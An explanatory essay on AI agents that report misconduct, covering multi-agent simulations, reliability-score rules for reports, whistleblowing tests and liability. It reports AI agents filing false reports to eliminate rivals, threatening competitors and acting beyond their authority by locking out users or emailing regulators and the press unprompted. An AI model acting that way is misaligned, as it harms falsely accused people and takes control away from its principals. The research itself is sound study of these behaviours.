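Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, built three simulated environments in which language models compete and can report one another. In the first, agents advertise products on social media and earn a point for each vote from simulated users. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and the one that users prefer earns a point. In the third, fishing companies share a lake, and the fish can die out if the companies catch too many. Each environment has written norms adapted from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. In the simplest version, any report immediately removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

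Ye and Steinhardt designed half the agents to behave badly. They made some by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code, which have nothing to do with advertising, fishing or reports. They gave others prompts ranging from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit suggestion to use reports as a weapon.

The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms far more often than the good ones. In the advertising and chatbot environments, the bad agents also filed many false reports against competitors, and good agents were eliminated nearly as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents, but no good ones, wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a rival. In rare cases, bad agents threatened competitors or tried to get other agents to join in a report.

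In the fishery, the same fine-tuned agents mostly reported accurately. A company that overfishes reduces everyone's catch, so even a selfish agent gains by getting rid of it, whereas in advertising an honest rival is as much an obstacle as a dishonest one. The agents' accuracy seems to have depended on whether accurate reports benefited them. But agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds.

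A second model family behaved the same way, and bad agents filed more false reports when they were fine-tuned on more examples. The number of competitors made no clear difference. One weakness is that a language model was used to identify false reports. Compared with a stronger model, it gave the same verdict on 81–89% of agents and tended to miss violations, so some of the "false" reports may have been accurate. Missed violations wouldn't explain why bad agents filed a much higher share of false reports than good agents did.

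### Giving unreliable accusers less weight

The obvious fix is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt had a very small language model examine the accused agent's recent actions, and they removed the agent only if the checker found a clear violation. This helped, but an agent whose report was rejected could file another in the next round, and the platform had to run a check on every report. They then tried removing any agent whose report the checker rejected. That discourages lying, but it punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a campaign of false accusations.

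Their better idea was to keep a reliability score for each reporter:

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*),

where *v* is the number of its reports that the checker has upheld and *f* the number it has rejected. A newcomer starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total against the accused, and the platform runs a check only when the total reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check, while an agent with a record of false reports needs others to back it up.

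An agent can cheat this score by mixing true reports with false ones. Ye and Steinhardt therefore made false reports count more than true ones, and made each false report count more than the last. If the first counts as *k*, the second counts as 2*k* and the third as 3*k*, which gives

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

The table shows the score of an agent that lies in half its reports, with *k* = 3.

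| True and false reports so far | All reports count equally | Each false report counts as 3 | False reports count as 3, 6, 9 and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 of each | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 of each | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 10 of each | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The first two scores settle at about 0.5 and 0.25, so the liar keeps some influence however long it keeps lying. With escalating penalties, the score keeps falling. After ten reports of each kind, it takes ten reports of that weight to trigger one check.

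Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each rule separated bad agents (here, the fine-tuned ones) from good ones. In the next table, higher scores are better, and a rule that removed agents at random would score 1.

| Rule | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check first, and remove the reporter if the report fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
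| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The best rule removed about half as many good agents as the simplest rule while catching the same share of bad ones. The score with escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. Removing failed reporters worked best when prompts had told agents to abuse the reports, because those agents accused so many rivals that they were soon expelled themselves. This rule did worse than chance among the fine-tuned chatbots.

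Escalating penalties might work less well over a longer period. An honest agent that is wrong in one report out of ten has a score of 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 1,000, because the penalty for its mistakes grows faster than the credit for its accurate reports. The honest agents that report most often would eventually have almost no influence. Letting old mistakes expire would fix this, but it would also let agents that lie regain influence by waiting.

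The rules also depend on the checker having evidence to examine. An advertising platform can look at the reported post, but a marketplace that receives a complaint about an unpaid court judgment would have to locate the judgment and find out whether the manufacturer has paid. Ye and Steinhardt also acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could try to fool the checker, which their simulations don't test.

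### Reports that nobody asked for

The agents in these simulations had permission to report, and a platform was ready to handle their accusations. Developers have also found agents contacting outsiders on their own initiative. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it warned of this in the model's system card, which describes its tests and risks. According to the passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, when users were engaged in egregious wrongdoing and the model had access to a command line and instructions that included something like "take initiative", it would frequently lock users out of systems or send mass emails to the media and law enforcement.

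Earlier models had done the same, though less readily. Anthropic thought such whistleblowing was perhaps appropriate in principle but could misfire if users gave the agent incomplete or misleading information. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* covered the angry reaction. Anthropic also had one model stage 414 test conversations with Opus 4 and another score them for attempts to whistleblow, among other things. These scores help compare models, but they don't show how often whistleblowing would happen in ordinary use, because the testers decided how often the model would come across wrongdoing.

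Independent tests followed, including SnitchBench, which gives a model evidence of great harm and counts how often it contacts the authorities or the press. Willison published a report that a model wrote in one run about a fictional drug trial. In it, the model alleges that the company disclosed only 15 of more than 102 serious adverse events and concealed at least 12 deaths. A regulator who received such a report about a real company could not tell from the text whether the agent had understood the documents.

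*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test that counts disclosures made without the user's approval, whether to the government or to the company's own compliance office. Reporting rates differed widely between model families. Models reported more often when their instructions urged them to act morally, and less often when the task was complex or came with more tools and a detailed workflow. How readily an agent accuses its principal therefore depends partly on details that the principal may not have thought about.

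These tests covered only a handful of grave crimes. Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, wrote 330 scenarios set in companies, schools and police forces. Some involve serious harm to the public, such as a firm that avoids the word "fire" in documents about its burning batteries. Others concern only the organisation, such as staff using company equipment privately, or only the individual, such as looking for another job. The agent is given a routine task, such as summarising a folder of documents, and the evidence is spread across several files. Six of the ten models reported users to someone else without being instructed to, and several, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in at least 3–30% of cases. When Gemini inferred from its instructions that an employer was monitoring staff, it treated the monitoring as the misconduct and in several cases emailed outside regulators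 about it.

An agent can also disclose information without contacting the authorities. *Why did my model do that?* describes a test in which a model was told to improve an email seeking investors for a company in Myanmar. The model found a legal review showing that the company's main client used the company's product to surveil and target the population. Sometimes the model improved the email, sometimes it refused, and sometimes it added its concerns to the email, where the investors would have read them.

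### What developers now tell their agents

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, discusses an agent that discovers its operator is committing a massive fraud that will harm thousands of people. Anthropic grants that the case for intervening seems compelling, but still wants Claude to raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline to continue, preferably before starting the task.

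Its reasons concern the agent's situation more than the agent's intelligence. The agent may not know of a legitimate explanation, or that an investigation is already under way. It often can't check a claim, take time to reflect or ask a colleague. Someone may have planted the evidence to provoke a harmful intervention, as a competitor could with one forged memo. Many copies of the model work at once and may repeat the same error, as with the correlated mistakes discussed earlier. A series of plausible steps can also lead to a conclusion that would be harmful to act on.

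Anthropic accepts that an agent could in principle be justified in reporting severe misconduct to an outside body without permission, once it has exhausted other options. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to treat this as essentially ruled out, because it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough, mistakes could do serious damage, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. It expects to give Claude more latitude as tools for verifying facts and sharing context improve. In its Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to adopt the goal of enforcing laws or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

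Serious crime is rare, which is a further argument for restraint. Suppose that copies of an agent work for a million firms, and 100 of the firms are committing serious fraud. If the agent reports 30% of the frauds and wrongly accuses one innocent firm in 1,000, it will send the authorities about 30 accurate reports and 1,000 false ones. Investigators would soon stop reading the agent's reports. And if people expected their agents to report them for minor matters, they would stop giving the agents the access they need to be useful.

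### The case against restraint

An agent that never reports anything is convenient for people who want to commit fraud. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were more likely to request profitable misconduct from AI agents than from human ones, and the AI agents were more likely to comply. They conclude that third parties who can report misconduct can limit the harm. Companies that replace bookkeepers with agents may therefore lose both the person who might have refused to commit fraud and the person who might have reported it. The previous section's argument for participation also applies here, where the principal is the violator.

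*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that the failures seen so far are weak evidence of what agents could do with training. Developers regard whistleblowing as an unwanted side effect, so nobody has trained models to do it well, for example to match the strength of a report to the strength of the evidence. AI systems that work inside an AI company can read its files and internal messages, and so may see evidence of misconduct that few employees would. This is a good reason to research such training, but it doesn't justify letting today's agents email the police, because nobody could rely on a model's accusations without evidence that few of them are false.

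Raising concerns and declining to continue have weaknesses as responses to crime. A fraudster whose agent objects learns that the evidence is visible, and can hide it better or switch to an agent that won't object. These responses work much better when the user has made a mistake, or when someone honest in the company reads the objection.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, propose to allow whistleblowing under fixed rules. They start from the fact that an AI agent has two masters, the producer that makes or deploys it and the user it serves, and they confine whistleblowing to reports about the producer. A report gets protection only if it meets several conditions:

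- The agent had legitimate access to the information.
- It alleges serious wrongdoing by the producer.
- Its account is coherent, and reliable evidence doesn't contradict it.
- It goes to the producer's own compliance office first, then to an independent auditor and finally to a regulator. The agent can skip the first step only in urgent cases or if the compliance office fails to act.

The institution that handles the report replaces the agent's identity with a pseudonym and keeps the real identity in a protected file that only investigators can open. It treats any other disclosure of secrets through a reporting channel as unauthorised.

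One proposed use of a reporting agent is in the pop-ups that ask website visitors for permission to collect their data. Studies have found that some sites collect the data whatever the visitor answers. An agent running the pop-up could notice this and tell the company, then an auditor if nothing changed, and eventually the regulator and the user.

This order would filter out many false accusations before they did much damage, because a compliance officer can dismiss a mistaken report before it reaches the police. But it lets the accused company see the accusation first. Slavkovik and colleagues also concede that companies have little reason to build such agents, which add costs, reveal practices companies would rather keep quiet, and could help attackers extract secrets. A legislature would probably have to require them.

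Slavkovik and colleagues treat reports about users as a question of confidentiality, like a doctor's duty to a patient. They discuss a smart home that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room and calls the police, and they favor very strong privacy protection in the home. Jeong and colleagues' scenarios about job searches suggest that this protection should also cover some things people do at work.

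### What a ban means for software

A person who makes a false accusation may lose friends or a job, or have to pay damages, but an AI agent has no friends, job or money to lose. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, the only sanction is removal, which works because nobody can return under another name. On a real platform, an operator could start a second copy of a removed agent within seconds.

The reliability score has the same problem. With *k* = 3, an agent that has filed three false reports and no accurate ones has a score of about 0.1. It would need 36 accurate reports in a row to get back to the newcomer's 0.67, but opening a new account would restore that score immediately. A platform could give newcomers a lower score, but honest newcomers would then have less influence too. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, describes this dilemma and argues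 that if people can change their names freely, a community has to distrust everyone who is new.

A lasting identity would solve part of this. If a certificate tied each agent to its operator, as the Knight paper proposes, a ban could apply to every agent the operator runs. Someone would still have to decide what counts as the same agent after the operator changes its instructions or moves it to another model. Banning one running copy would punish nobody, and banning the underlying model would also punish thousands of operators who had done nothing wrong. A sanction can deter false reports only if it reaches someone who has something to lose and can change how the agent behaves. That is usually the operator or the principal, and sometimes the developer.

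When Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, the airline was held responsible just as it would have been for a mistake on its website, so courts have some precedent for holding companies liable for their software's errors. Slavkovik and colleagues regard liability for an AI agent's accusations as unsettled. They ask who should be liable for a wrongful report, and whether the European Union's 2019 directive protecting whistleblowers also protects engineers who build an agent that reports wrongdoing.

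Holding the principal liable is reasonable when its agent accuses someone else on the principal's behalf. If the retailer's agent wrongly tells a marketplace that the manufacturer defies court orders, the retailer chose to use the agent and may be able to recover its losses from the developer. But if the agent wrongly accuses the retailer itself, the principal is the victim, and only the developer, or whoever set the agent's instructions, could be responsible.

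Liability would also bring back the free-rider problem, which easy reporting had nearly solved. A retailer that has to pay for every false accusation but shares the benefit of accurate ones with the whole market does best by turning off its agent's reporting and relying on other firms' reports. The reliability score avoids this because a false report reduces the agent's influence instead of costing the retailer money, but it is less effective against a liar who doesn't care about future influence. Platforms could combine the score with liability by reserving damages for deliberate or reckless false accusations.

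### Whom the public wants to punish

Punishing the principal may not satisfy people who blame the machine. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews the small amount of research on this question. In studies by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, participants said they wanted to punish AI systems for the harm they caused. But participants were largely unwilling to let the systems own assets or be independent, so the systems had little that could be taken away. Participants also doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deterrence, and thought at best it might reform the system. In an older experiment, people who had received an unfair share from a computer program gave up some of their own money to reduce the program's, although they later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it.

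Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which the law punishes a developer or nobody at all and victims still feel wronged. Some legal scholars have suggested deleting the offending system or making it work for the public good, much as courts fine corporations or order them to do community service. It is unclear whether people would see either as punishment, particularly since a company can delete one copy and run another. Ungless and colleagues also warn that companies might encourage people to blame the AI to avoid blame themselves.

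The way people treat human wrongdoers gives some reason to think that such excuses would fail. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had people choose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while a carbon-offset charity received 40. Some had first read advice from GPT-4 or a person recommending one of the options. Then 633 Americans, as third parties, could each spend up to 20 of their own 70 points to punish these choices. Each point spent took three from the person punished, which is the usual rate.

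Third parties spent an average of 5.4 points punishing a selfish person who had received no advice, 4.3 on one who had followed advice to be selfish, and 6.1 on one who had ignored advice to be generous. Following bad advice therefore reduced the punishment, and it made no difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human. Yet the third parties considered selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a person's. If this carries over to accusations, a manager who drops or reports an innocent supplier on an agent's recommendation can expect about as much leniency as one who listened to a colleague.

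In this experiment, third parties could punish only people who had made the choice themselves. A manager whose agent sends a false accusation on its own may have chosen only to install the agent, and people might judge that more leniently or want to punish the agent.
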